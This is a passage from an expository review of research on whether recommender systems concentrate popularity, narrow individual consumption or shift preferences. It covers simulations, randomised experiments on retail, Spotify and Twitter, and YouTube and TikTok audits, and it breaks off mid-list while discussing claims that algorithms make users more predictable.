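Several earlier studies had reported that recommenders make each person's consumption more varied and the population's consumption less varied. These two changes are compatible, although researchers call the combination the diversity paradox. In the toy platform's case of individual narrowing, Ana watches only baking, Ben only chess, Carla only football and Dev only travel, at ten videos a week each, so the collective Gini and every viewer's entropy are 0. A recommender then shifts half of each person's viewing to something new, which is baking for Ben, Carla and Dev, and chess for Ana. Each person's viewing is now more varied, with an entropy of 1 bit. But the channels now have 20, 10, 5 and 5 views, and the collective Gini has risen to 0.31.

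Most of the same team had found this pattern a few months earlier in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), which used only the Amazon data and mostly compared end states. Going from no adoption to full adoption lowered the average individual Gini by between 11% and 35%, depending on the algorithm. A lower individual Gini means a person spreads their purchases more evenly over the things they buy. The team concluded that the loop broadens individual purchases while concentrating demand.

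The 2026 paper revises that conclusion by following each simulation through time. End states still make high adoption look diversifying, sharply so on Last.fm and only mildly on Amazon. But at every adoption rate, the individual Gini rose from month to month. These invented numbers show how both can be true:

| Adoption rate | Individual Gini, month 1 | Individual Gini, month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
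| 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

In both rows, consumption becomes less even by 0.20. Comparing only the values in the last column gives the opposite impression, that recommendations make people's consumption more even, because 0.45 is lower than 0.60. According to Barlacchi and colleagues, the adoption rate mostly sets a curve's starting level and has little influence on its direction. They call the apparent gain in individual diversity "illusory".

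That word seems wrong, because the effect of a recommender is the difference between what happens with it and without it, which in the table is the difference between the rows. After 24 months, the people who follow recommendations still have more even consumption. The rise along each row does predict what will happen to users, but it also occurs at an adoption rate of 0, where nobody follows a recommendation. The recommender cannot cause the rise there, and the similar rise at other rates may have the same cause as the rise at 0.

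### Restaurants and bars in New York

Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo (2026), in *The urban impact of AI*, ran a similar simulation for apps that suggest places to go. They used check-ins on the Foursquare app by 1,083 people at 23,459 venues in New York. The program took the type of each outing from the real data and simulated only the choice of venue, so a person who had gone to a restaurant that evening still went to a restaurant, but possibly a different one. The recommender retrained every week for about three months.

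The paradox appeared again across adoption rates. With MultiVAE, a neural network that predicts visits from a compressed summary of each person's history, full adoption lowered the average individual Gini from about 0.2 to 0.09 but raised the collective Gini from about 0.48 to 0.70. ItemKNN was again the exception, reducing the collective Gini slightly, to 0.44. Results were similar for Tokyo and for MultiVAE with daily retraining.

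Mauro and colleagues also looked at where the extra individual variety came from. In the original data, the most popular tenth of venues accounted for 33% of all links between a person and a venue. That tenth accounted for 57% of simulated people's first visits to a venue under MultiVAE. People were trying places that were new to them, but different people were largely trying the same ones.

This is useful support from a different domain, but it is not fully independent, because Luca Pappalardo co-wrote this paper and the two by Barlacchi and colleagues, and all three simulations share the same basic design.

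### How much the results depend on the assumptions

In the 2026 simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, a shopper who ignores the recommender picks from a set of candidates. The set is 40% items most popular with everyone that month, 40% items she has bought most often, and 20% random items that are new to her. Within the set, popularity adds to an item's appeal, and it adds more when her past purchases are more uneven. So buying a lot of coffee makes her more likely to find coffee among her candidates, and if it makes her purchases more uneven, it also makes popular items more attractive to her. This feedback loop doesn't involve the recommender, and it could well account for the narrowing at an adoption rate of 0.

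Similarly, in the New York simulation, a person who chooses for herself tries a new venue with probability 0.6 × S^−0.21, where S is the number of different venues she has visited. This probability is 32% after 20 venues and 23% after 100. Otherwise she returns to old places, favouring those she has visited most. This rule is reasonable because it comes from research on how people actually move around. But almost any list of suggestions will look diverse compared with the choices of someone who returns to old places so often. If people explored more when left alone, the same recommender might seem to narrow their choices. Barlacchi and colleagues cite work by Zeng and colleagues in which the choice of behavioural model significantly changed the predicted diversity.

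The measure of individual diversity is also problematic because it covers only items a person has already consumed. Someone who buys nothing but coffee gets a Gini of 0, the score for perfectly even consumption. A shopper who each month buys coffee twice and one product she has never bought before has counts of 2 and 1 after the first month, which gives a Gini of 0.17. After six months she has bought coffee 12 times and six other products once each, and her Gini is 0.52. After 24 months it is 0.63. Her habits haven't changed and she has tried 24 new products, yet by this measure her diversity has fallen steadily. This effect may explain some of the decline that Barlacchi and colleagues report at every adoption rate. Counting how many different items each person consumed per month would help separate it from real narrowing.

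Results are also hard to combine across simulations. Lucherini and colleagues surveyed 15 simulation studies of recommenders and online information and found very little consistency in the measures. Each study of filter bubbles defined the term differently. *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022) notes growing concern about how varied and opaque the methods and assumptions of such studies are. Even the direction of an effect can depend on the algorithm. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a simulation in which a recommender based on item content reduced the concentration of sales, while one based on similar users' choices increased it.

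Simulations are better at showing that a mechanism can work than at estimating how large its effect is. Chaney and colleagues showed that retraining can make people behave more alike without serving them better, even if their tastes never change. Mauro and colleagues showed how each person's choices can become more varied while the population's choices become more concentrated. They describe their work as a what-if analysis that offers conjectures for others to test. None of these papers measured how often real users follow recommendations on the platforms they simulate.

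An adoption rate of 0 doesn't quite represent a world without recommenders, either. Barlacchi and colleagues estimated each shopper's willingness to explore from their real purchases on Amazon, which was already recommending products. So even simulated shoppers who ignore all recommendations have habits that earlier recommendations may have helped form.

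## Do deployed systems make popular items more popular?

In most studies of real users, rankings and recommendations raised the share of attention that went to popular items, though researchers have disagreed about search engines. There is much less evidence that the effect compounds. The typical study lasted a few weeks and compared people who saw recommendations with people who didn't, which mostly measures a single pass through the loop. To demonstrate a degenerate loop, researchers would also need to see the gap grow over repeated passes.

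### The same songs in eight worlds

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a music website, Music Lab, so that they could watch the same market develop several times. It offered 48 songs by bands that visitors almost certainly didn't know. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it and then download it for free. The site randomly assigned a fifth of them to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads and ended with about 700 participants.

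The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 14,341 people in all. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, they appeared in a single column, which in the eight worlds was sorted by number of downloads.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal, as measured by the Gini coefficient, in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Downloads in the worlds were also more unequal in the second experiment, when the site sorted songs by popularity. This second comparison is less secure because people were not randomly assigned to one experiment or the other. The layout changed along with the order, and the share of women rose from 36% to 74%, probably because the two experiments recruited from different parts of a website for teenagers. Salganik and colleagues doubt that the change in participants mattered much.

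Success also became harder to predict. A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. The songs that the independent group liked best never did very badly in the worlds, and its least favourite songs never did extremely well, but Salganik and colleagues found that almost any other result was possible. Every world had the same songs, starting counts and mix of people. The worlds diverged because early visitors happened to make different choices and later visitors responded to them. This is path dependence, where the outcome depends on the order of early events as well as the starting conditions.

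The Pólya urn, a standard model from probability theory, shows how much early luck can matter. Suppose two equally good songs, A and B, start with one imaginary download each, and each visitor picks a song with probability equal to its share of downloads. If the first visitor picks A, the second picks A with probability 2/3. After ten visitors, all eleven possible splits from 10–0 to 0–10 are equally likely, so the probability that one song gets all ten real downloads is 2/11, or 18%. If visitors ignored the counts and chose by coin toss, that probability would be only 0.2%.

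Even so, a song's lead in the urn model neither grows nor shrinks on average, because its expected share after the next download equals its current share. By the thousandth download, one more choice moves the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and each world settles at a different split. Different winners in identical worlds therefore show that the effect of early luck lasts, but not that it keeps growing.

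Music Lab did have a live loop, because every download changed what the next visitor saw, although the site had no model to retrain. The Gini coefficient stayed fairly stable as participants accumulated, and Salganik and colleagues concluded that adding more would probably not have changed the results much. The loop therefore seems to have settled rather than kept increasing inequality. But the Gini coefficient was again cumulative, so it was slow to reflect late changes, and each person could take part only once. The researchers also expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where marketing and media attention add to it.

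### Recommendations in an online shop

A personalised recommender could in principle send each shopper to a different obscure product, unlike a bestseller list, which is the same for everyone. Chris Anderson predicted in *The Long Tail* that recommenders would mainly help people move from hits to niches. Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, tested this prediction with a randomised experiment on the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers.

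For two weeks in August 2013, the retailer showed about 10% of visitors a panel headed "People who viewed this item also viewed" and another 10% a similar panel based on purchases. The others saw no panel. The data cover 1,138,238 people and 82,290 products. Both panels used collaborative filtering, which recommends products that tend to appear together in people's histories. Every three days, the system recalculated which products appeared together.

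Both panels raised the Gini coefficient of purchases across the shop's product subcategories, and the purchase-based panel raised it more. Lee and Hosanagar adjusted for the larger size of the group without panels. They also compared the shares of the top-selling subcategories:

| Subcategories, ranked by sales | Share of purchases, no panel | Share of purchases, purchase-based panel |
|---|---|---|
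| Top one | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Top five | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| Top quarter | 81.5% | 84.0% |
| Top half | 96.1% | 96.8% |

The top five subcategories gained 4.5 points, 2.0 from the rest of the top quarter and 2.5 from everything below it, so the panel lowered the share of fairly popular subcategories almost as much as that of less popular ones.

With the purchase-based panel, the Gini coefficient rose in 15 of the retailer's 16 departments and stayed level in clothing, but only seven of the increases were statistically significant. The coefficient rose from 0.68 to 0.80 in home and pets, and from 0.71 to 0.81 in toys. With the view-based panel, it rose significantly in four departments and fell slightly in four others. When Lee and Hosanagar measured concentration across individual products instead of subcategories, it rose significantly in every department.

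Niche products still sold more than they would have without the panels. Buyers who saw the purchase-based panel bought 2.56 items on average, compared with 2.44 for buyers who saw no panel, and niche products got part of that increase. Their share of sales can fall even when they sell more, because total sales may grow faster. For example, if niche sales rise from 20 to 20.5 while total sales rise from 100 to 105, the niche share falls from 20% to 19.5%.

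Individual shoppers' purchases did not become consistently less varied, but most buyers bought only one item, so there was little variety to measure. With the purchase-based panel, people bought from more subcategories, but they tended to add the same ones as each other. Barlacchi and colleagues' simulated shoppers did much the same at high adoption rates.

Because the retailer assigned visitors at random, this is strong evidence that a deployed recommender can concentrate sales, but it is weak evidence about whether the effect compounds. The system retrained about four times during the experiment, but 77% of the visitors in the data saw no panel, which diluted the recommender's influence on what it learned. Lee and Hosanagar also compared totals for the whole two weeks, so we can't tell from their figures whether the gap widened with each retraining. The panels concentrated sales compared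 with showing nothing, but they might well have spread sales out compared with showing everyone the same bestsellers.

### Measured bias in music, film and anime

Collaborative filtering favours hits partly because it has little to go on when few people have bought or watched an item. Kowald (2025), in *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain*, measured the resulting bias in logs from Last.fm, MovieLens and MyAnimeList, a website for fans of Japanese animation. Kowald divided 3,000 users of each service into three equal groups by their liking for popular items, then calculated each group's popularity lift:

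lift = (average popularity of recommended items − average popularity of items in the users' histories) / average popularity of items in the users' histories

A lift of 0 means that the recommended items are, on average, as popular as the items people had already consumed. Kowald tested UserKNN, which recommends what similar users liked, and NMF, a form of matrix factorisation.

| Log and algorithm | Niche tastes | Middle group | Mainstream tastes |
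|---|---|---|---|
| Music, UserKNN | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Music, NMF | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Film, UserKNN | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Film, NMF | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Anime, UserKNN | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Anime, NMF | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

With UserKNN, the films recommended to people with niche tastes were on average 64% more popular than the films in their histories. Some difference between groups is expected, because if everyone got the same list of moderately popular films, those films would be more popular than the ones niche viewers had watched and less popular than the ones mainstream viewers had watched. But the recommended films were more popular than the ones in people's histories for every group, so the algorithms also pushed the whole audience towards more popular films.

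The pattern is the opposite for music, which Kowald attributes to repeated listening. The measure counts an artist once whether a person has played them once or 500 times, so it can misrepresent what that person mostly listens to. In all three logs, though, predictions were least accurate for the niche group.

Kowald ran the algorithms on stored data, and no user saw the recommendations. The lift therefore measures how far the recommendations initially shift toward or away from popular items. It doesn't measure how many people would have followed the recommendations or what the next model would have learned from them.

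### Twitter before and after "Who to Follow"

On 30 July 2010, Twitter launched "Who to Follow", a box of suggested accounts, and extended it to all users over about a week. *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) compared the four weeks before the launch with the four weeks after the rollout. New follows rose from 7.7 million to 9.5 million a day. Accounts with fewer than 10,000 followers gained followers roughly 15% faster than before, while those with 100,000 or more gained them about 50% faster. The study had no control group, but the increase coincided with the launch, and Twitter released no other major product at the time.

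The natural guess is that Twitter recommended celebrities too often. Su and colleagues found a less obvious cause. The feature mostly suggested accounts followed by the people a user already followed. They modelled this as two random steps through the network, first from Ana to an account she follows, then to an account that one follows. If the network's links are otherwise random, they proved that

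P(Ana is recommended account j) ≈ followers of j / all follow links on the network

An account with ten times the followers therefore gets about ten times the recommendations. If every recommendation were equally likely to lead to a follow, the feature would add the same percentage of followers to every account each day.

However, before the launch, accounts with more than a million followers had been growing by only about 0.1% a day, compared with 0.3% for those with 100 to 1,000. If the feature added 0.05 percentage points to both rates, an illustrative figure from Su and colleagues, the big accounts would grow 50% faster than before and the small ones 17% faster, which is close to what happened. Users' responses also contributed. In October 2015, users accepted suggestions of the most popular accounts at more than three times the average rate. By then, Twitter was recommending those accounts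 somewhat less often per follower than smaller ones, probably because it had deliberately reduced their weight.

The share of new follows going to accounts with more than 10,000 followers rose from 25% to 29%, which counts as popularity amplification. However, the biggest accounts had the lowest percentage growth both before and after the launch, so smaller established accounts were still catching up in relative terms, but more slowly.

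Twitter's feature could form a loop without retraining, because each new follower makes an account more likely to be recommended. Four weeks was too short for this loop to have much effect. A large account that gained an extra 0.05% a day would end the period with about 1.4% more followers than otherwise, and therefore about 1.4% more recommendations. Nearly all of the 50% boost must therefore be the direct effect of the new feature.

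Su and colleagues caution that their estimates apply only to the period around the launch, and that some of the extra follows would probably have happened later anyway. The long-run effect could even go in the opposite direction. In the simulations in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023), friend-of-friend suggestions could make the number of connections per person more equal at first but much less equal in the long term.

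### Do search engines entrench popular pages?

Researchers who studied web search had already proposed a compounding feedback loop, which Frieze et al. describe in *The Influence of Search Engines on Preferential Attachment*. When a search engine ranks a page highly, people who write web pages find it more often, and some of them link to it. Because the engine treats links as a sign of importance, the page's rank then rises further or becomes harder to dislodge.

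In *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, Cho and Roy (2004) argued that search engines were making popular pages more popular. They used web data to show that popular pages were gaining popularity while new pages went largely unnoticed. They then calculated how much longer a new page would take to attract a large audience if search engines put only popular pages at the top of their results. According to Frieze et al., the estimate was that it could take more than 60 times as long, so a page that would otherwise have become well known in a month would need more than five years. That figure comes from a mathematical model with a severe assumption about ranking, and nobody observed such a delay. The trend in the web data is also ambiguous, because popular pages can attract more visitors and links without help from a search engine.

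Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006), in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, compared this vicious-cycle argument with the traffic that pages actually received. An earlier version of the paper, *The egalitarian effect of search engines*, explains that if people reached pages only by following links, a page's traffic would be roughly proportional to the number of links pointing to it. A search engine that amplified popularity should give a page with ten times the links more than ten times the visitors. They found traffic less concentrated than the vicious-cycle argument predicts.

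Their explanation is that people search for different things. Imagine a web of 1,000 pages, divided equally among 100 topics, and a search engine that always puts the most-linked matching page first. If everyone typed the same general query and clicked the first result, one page would get all the traffic. If searches were instead spread evenly over the topics, 100 pages would get 1% each. A page on clarinet repair with only 20 links could come first for its own query because the web's most popular pages are about other topics.

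This explanation weakens Cho and Roy's claim about the web as a whole, but entrenchment is still possible within a topic. In the imaginary web, 100 pages share the traffic and the other 900 get none. A better guide to clarinet repair would still have to displace the top-ranked page, which keeps getting the visitors who might link to it. Traffic totals for the whole web could look fairly equal even if this happened in every topic.

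## Do deployed systems narrow what each person sees?

Studies of real platforms disagree about whether recommenders narrow what each person sees and chooses, largely because they make different comparisons. Researchers can compare a person's viewing with their viewing a year earlier, with what they find on their own, with a list of popular titles, or with the feed of an account with no history. The same recommender can seem to narrow viewing by one comparison and broaden it by another. For example, a person's viewing may narrow over a year, but less than it would have without recommendations.

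### Film ratings over many years

*Exploring the filter bubble* (Nguyen, Hui and colleagues, 2014) found this pattern in data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by the University of Minnesota. According to Communications of the ACM, the data covered 17 years. Nguyen explains that the team left out each user's first 15 ratings because the site had proposed those films to learn about the new user. They also left out ratings from the next three months, when people might still be rating films they had seen before joining. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and used descriptive tags to measure how similar the films in each block were.

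The range of films that the site recommended to each user narrowed slightly over time, as did the range that users rated. But the narrowing was smaller for people who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks than for people who had never taken any. Nguyen suggested to Communications of the ACM that because a film takes two or three hours, people avoid unfamiliar ones unless a confident prediction makes the risk seem worthwhile.

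MovieLens users chose for themselves whether to follow the recommendations, so the followers may simply have been more adventurous. The narrowing among users who ignored the recommendations is more informative, because recommendations they didn't take can hardly explain it. In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation, shoppers' choices also narrowed at an adoption rate of 0, although the simulation's rules may have guaranteed that result. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* offers a model of the MovieLens result in which each person consumes increasingly similar items even without recommendations. In the model, recommendations reduce this narrowing but make different users' choices more alike.

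### Listening on Spotify

Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, compared the same people's "organic" and "programmed" listening. They counted a play as organic if the listener had searched for the song or played it from a collection or another user's playlist, and as programmed if it came from a personalised playlist, a curated playlist or an automatically generated radio station. Their main dataset covers more than 100 million listeners and about 70 billion plays over 28 days in July 2019.

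Entropy treats two Beatles songs as no more alike than a funk song and a Gregorian chant. To avoid this, the researchers used 850 million playlists to represent each song as a vector, placing songs that often appear together close to each other. A listener's score is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of the songs they played and the mean of those songs' vectors. Lower scores mean more variety. The score is 1 if all the vectors point the same way, and cos 45° = 0.71 if someone plays two songs equally often and their vectors are equally long and at right angles.

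For the vast majority of listeners, programmed listening was less varied than organic listening. Anderson and colleagues don't claim that recommendations caused the difference, since people may choose a radio station because they want to hear similar music. Their programmed category also mixes algorithmic recommendations with those of human editors. *Follow the guides* (2021), another study of music streaming, found that these two kinds of recommendation may have opposite effects on the variety of people's listening, depending on the type of user.

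The Spotify team also followed listeners for a year. Listeners' diversity scores in July 2018 had a correlation of 0.72 with their scores a month later and 0.56 with those in July 2019. People whose listening became more varied had shifted from programmed to organic listening. However, the scores were percentile ranks among people who listened about as much, so they would stay the same if everybody's listening narrowed together. Their stability is therefore little evidence of whether a loop was narrowing listening as a whole.

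### New users of a social media platform

*Understanding the Dynamics of Information Cocoons on Social Media Platforms* (2025) tried to separate narrowing by users from narrowing by the platform. It followed 118,386 new users. Within a year, 55.7% of them fell into an "information cocoon", defined as a loss of information diversity and measured with entropy. Users' choices (the "selection cocoon") played a larger role than algorithms (the "recommendation cocoon").

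This fits the MovieLens result, but responsibility is hard to divide between the user and the platform in a live feed. If Ana skips two chess videos, the app may show her less chess, and next month she will have fewer chess videos to choose from. She made the original choice, but the platform turned it into a lasting change in her feed, so any split of responsibility depends on how that change is counted. The 55.7% also depends on how much diversity a person must lose to count as being in a cocoon, and the study had no comparison group without recommendations to show how many people would have lost it anyway.

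Less active users were among the most susceptible to narrowing. If narrowing came mainly from a loop that strengthens with each click, one would expect more of it among active users, since they click more. The finding may partly reflect the measure, because someone who views only a few items cannot spread them over many categories.

### An experiment with podcasts

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment on 852,937 paying Spotify users who had never streamed a podcast there. For two weeks in April and May 2019, they all had ten suggestions near the top of the app's home screen, under the heading "Podcasts to Try". One group got the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country. A neural network chose the other group's podcasts, based mainly on the music each person had listened to.

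| Measure | Change with personalised suggestions |
|---|---|
| Podcast streams per user | +28.9% |
| Users who streamed any podcast | +36.3% |
| Entropy over categories, among people who streamed | −11.5% |
| The same, for streams started from the home screen | −17.7% |
| The same, for streams started elsewhere in the app | −3.3% |
| Differences between listeners' mixes of categories | +6.0% |
| Gini coefficient across the top 1,000 podcasts | from 0.692 to 0.642 |

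On Spotify, personalisation made each listener's podcasts less varied and made listeners less alike, the reverse of the diversity paradox. It also reduced concentration, whereas the shopping panels Lee and Hosanagar studied increased it. The comparison groups probably explain much of this difference, since the retailer's comparison group saw no panel and Spotify's saw a list of popular podcasts. Holtz and colleagues also point to differences in the algorithms, settings and measures.

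The entropy result comes from groups of streamers who were not directly comparable, because personalisation had brought in many listeners who would otherwise have streamed nothing. Holtz and colleagues therefore used a model based on age, gender and account age to estimate the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast with either list. These people's estimated entropy fell too, by about 0.1 bits.

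The diversity measure also depends on how podcasts are tagged. Spotify hid the shelf as soon as someone streamed or followed a podcast, and people who became listeners because of personalisation streamed only about 1.5 podcasts each on average. The researchers split every stream equally among the podcast's category tags, so someone who streamed one podcast tagged only "Comedy" would have an entropy of 0, while someone who streamed one podcast with four tags would have 2 bits. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the fall in entropy came from podcasts with fewer tags. The result is good evidence that personalisation changed which podcasts people tried, but weaker evidence that it narrowed their interests.

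Spotify set both lists before the experiment and did not update them, so the experiment measured a single pass through the loop. The effects shrank quickly after the experiment ended, and some disappeared. That counts against a lasting change in habits, but the app also made podcasts less prominent for a while afterwards, and in late May Spotify gave everyone, including the comparison group, the personalised shelf.

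Holtz and colleagues also describe a field experiment by Claussen and colleagues on a news website. Personalisation again reduced the variety of what each person read, even in parts of the site that weren't personalised.

### What automated accounts can detect

Researchers without a platform's cooperation can run an algorithm audit, in which they repeatedly give a system inputs and record its outputs to work out how it behaves. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) describes one approach that uses "sock puppets", simulated users that a program controls. The program can make an account watch any videos the researchers choose and record what the platform then recommends.

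The simplest sock puppets have no viewing history. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit by Ribeiro and colleagues that used such accounts and found that about 5% of recommendation paths on YouTube led from moderate to extreme channels. An audit like this can show that a route exists, but not how many people take it. It also can't detect a personal feedback loop, because the accounts have no past behaviour for the system to respond to. Ribeiro and colleagues also used comments to show that many real users moved from moderate to more extreme channels, but comments don't show whether recommendations led them there.

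Haroon and colleagues gave their accounts a history. They trained more than 100,000, each of which watched 100 videos from one of five political leanings for 30 seconds each. The program then recorded the homepage and followed the chain of "up next" videos. To estimate a video's slant, the researchers looked at people who had tweeted about it and counted how many well-known liberal accounts (L) and conservative accounts (C) those people followed:

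slant = (C − L) / (C + L)

Totals of 30 conservative and 10 liberal would give a slant of 0.5, which the paper classes as centre-right. Recommendations leaned the same way as the account's history and became more one-sided and more radical as the account followed them. The pattern was strongest for right-leaning accounts.

This audit can show how YouTube responds to someone who watches only one kind of political video and then accepts every suggestion, but not whether a real person with the same history would have watched more or less extreme videos without the suggestions.

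### Comparing bots with real viewers

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to supply that comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took viewing histories from a panel of US desktop users. Four automated accounts first watched the same 60 videos from one person's history. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the person had watched, while the other three, the "counterfactual bots", followed YouTube's recommendations for 60 videos. Of these three, one always chose the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar and one picked at random from the homepage.

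The researchers did this for 125 histories, 93 of them with heavy far-right viewing. Such histories make up 1.12% of their full sample. They scored each video by its channel's partisanship, on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08, and classed videos above 0.16 as far right.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real person had watched. In the paper's regression, the baseline gap was 0.047 for homepage picks, 0.029 for the top sidebar video and 0.016 for random sidebar picks. Each extra far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003. Other things equal, 30 more of them would widen it by 0.06 to 0.09, or about one standard deviation. For people who watched mostly centrist videos, the gap was small and stayed almost constant over the 60 videos, so there was no sign that following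 recommendations led to increasingly extreme videos. A separate test with far-left viewers gave similar results.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences and that the recommender, if anything, moderates it. Following only the recommendations did lead to milder videos. The conclusion about preferences is less secure, because real users' histories already include recommendations they accepted. According to Haroon and colleagues, an earlier study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues traced 8.5% of views of extreme videos to the homepage and 31.8% to video recommendations. Suppose one in five videos in Ben's feed is far right and he clicks only on those. A bot that picks from the feed at random will watch much milder videos than Ben, even though the feed supplied everything he watched. The experiment can't show what someone like Ben would have watched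 if YouTube had recommended nothing.

### Why the YouTube audits disagree

The two audits could both be right about the slant of recommendations. Suppose an account with no history gets videos with an average partisan score of 0, an account trained on Ben's history gets 0.10, and Ben himself watches videos averaging 0.18. The trained account's recommendations lean further towards Ben's politics than the new account's, but less far than the videos he watches.

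Several differences in design might explain why one audit found increasingly radical recommendations and the other found no drift, but the different baselines do not. Haroon and colleagues' accounts were not logged in, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues found in tests that YouTube's recommendations matched viewing history differently for logged-in and logged-out users. Haroon's accounts also watched only political videos, for 30 seconds each, whereas Hosseinmardi's copied the mix of videos that real people had watched and played each for half as long as the person had, up to ten minutes. Hosseinmardi's design is closer to how people use YouTube, so its result probably applies better to typical users. However, it covers only desktop viewing, and the bots compressed several months of activity into two or three days.

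Neither audit can show what YouTube did before 2019, when it changed its algorithm to reduce borderline content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues say their findings apply only to the period after that change.

### How long old preferences last

In a second experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured how soon YouTube stopped recommending far-right videos after an account stopped watching them. Accounts watched 30 videos from the history of a heavy far-right viewer, then switched to a centrist viewer's history. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from a centrist's. The homepage was also neutral on average by then, but it still showed a few far-right videos after 90. When the accounts had watched 120 far-right videos before switching, the sidebar adjusted just as fast, but the homepage took longer.

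The feed therefore seems to recover once viewing behaviour changes, with little sign of hysteresis in the sidebar and a slow return on the homepage. But in the experiment, a program changed what the account watched. A real person losing interest in far-right videos has to find something else to watch while the homepage still recommends some of them, and the experiment doesn't measure how many people manage to do so.

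### Short-video feeds

Researchers have recently run similar audits on TikTok, where the feed plays one video after another without the user needing to choose from a list. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used 68 accounts controlled by large language models, which also labelled the videos. It distinguishes between drift towards an account's preferences, towards a polarising topic, and towards one stance on that topic. It found a strong neutralising effect for some topics, such as climate change and vaccines. On US politics, the feed gradually drifted towards videos from the opposing side.

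Drift towards the other side is the opposite of what the filter-bubble theory predicts, though it may have had little to do with personalisation. The study suggests that events in the United States may have caused it. If one side produces most of the popular political videos in a given month, feeds can drift towards that side whatever their users do.

Researchers can separate the two causes by running copies of the same account at the same time, so that the news affects all of them equally. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) tests TikTok's feed controls this way, duplicating accounts after a shared initial run. Users have complained that the app keeps recommending similar videos after they press the "Not Interested" button.

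Results from one platform may not apply to another. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an audit by Bandy and Diakopoulos in which Twitter's algorithmic feed showed more niche partisan accounts and fewer bipartisan sources.

### What holds across the methods

Personalised recommendations usually resemble a person's past choices more than an unpersonalised list does, as they are designed to, though TikTok's political feed is an exception. There is fairly good evidence that people's choices can narrow without a recommender, so a fall in variety over time does not by itself show that a platform caused it.

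The evidence for a degenerate loop in individual feeds is much weaker. The podcast lists never changed in response to what people heard. The YouTube bots did give the system new data, but they showed no growing gap over 60 videos. The main evidence for such a loop is the increasingly radical recommendation trails that Haroon and colleagues found, but no real viewer closely resembles the accounts they used.

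The political audits also measure slant rather than variety. A feed that replaces five far-right channels with one mainstream channel becomes more moderate but less varied. To find out whether the loop narrows what people see, a platform would have to randomly give some users less personalisation for a year or more, keep retraining a separate model on each group's data, and compare the variety of the two groups' feeds and choices each month.

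## Do deployed systems change what people want or believe?

Randomised experiments show that changing a feed can shift some political opinions and feelings within days or weeks. Most of the measured shifts were small, several large experiments detected none, and no experiment lasted long enough to show whether such shifts compound.

### What a changed click can mean

Suppose Ana clicked on two baking videos a day in January and clicks on six a day in June. Her preference has shifted only if she has come to like baking more. The app may instead be showing her more baking videos, she may want something soothing during a bad week, or she may have discovered a good baking channel, which changes what she knows about but not what she likes.

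A feed can change a lot without changing what its user wants or believes. In the Harvard Gazette's *'Lately, my algorithm is trash'*, Emily Weinstein, who interviews teenagers about technology, describes a 17-year-old whose feed had filled with posts about school proms. The girl was tired of them but didn't think they had changed how she felt about prom.

Clicks are an unreliable sign of what people want. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) point out that a recommender predicts clicks while its designers hope to identify preferences, and that people can click mindlessly. People can also click in anger. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 users of X about their values and compared each person's answers with the posts in their feed. X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than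 posts that matched them, apparently because people engage more with content they disagree with. If a user starts replying to posts that infuriate him, the system may record a growing interest even though his opinions haven't changed.

Researchers can get around some of this by asking people about their attitudes away from the feed, and again later, once a passing mood would have faded. But the questions have to be about attitudes. Cunningham (2023), in a review of the evidence on media and polarisation, discusses an experiment in which Allcott and colleagues paid people to stay off Facebook for a month. They reported that political polarisation fell by 0.16 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average). However, their index included a question about exposure, namely how often people had seen news that helped them understand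 each party's point of view. Without that question, the effect halves and is no longer statistically significant.

### The claim that algorithms make people predictable

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that for an algorithm built to maximise clicks, "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." He added that people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably, so the algorithm would learn to push users towards extremes.

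Suppose Carla wants football videos on half of her evenings and travel videos on the other half, and the app can't tell which evening is which. If she clicks only on what suits her mood, the app gets a click on half of the evenings, whichever it recommends. If months of football videos left her wanting only football, the app could get a click every evening.

To establish that real systems do this, researchers would need to show that:

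- people's preferences changed, and not only their feeds, moods or information;
- the recommender caused the change, which requires a comparison with similar people who had a different feed;
- the change made people's clicks easier to predict;
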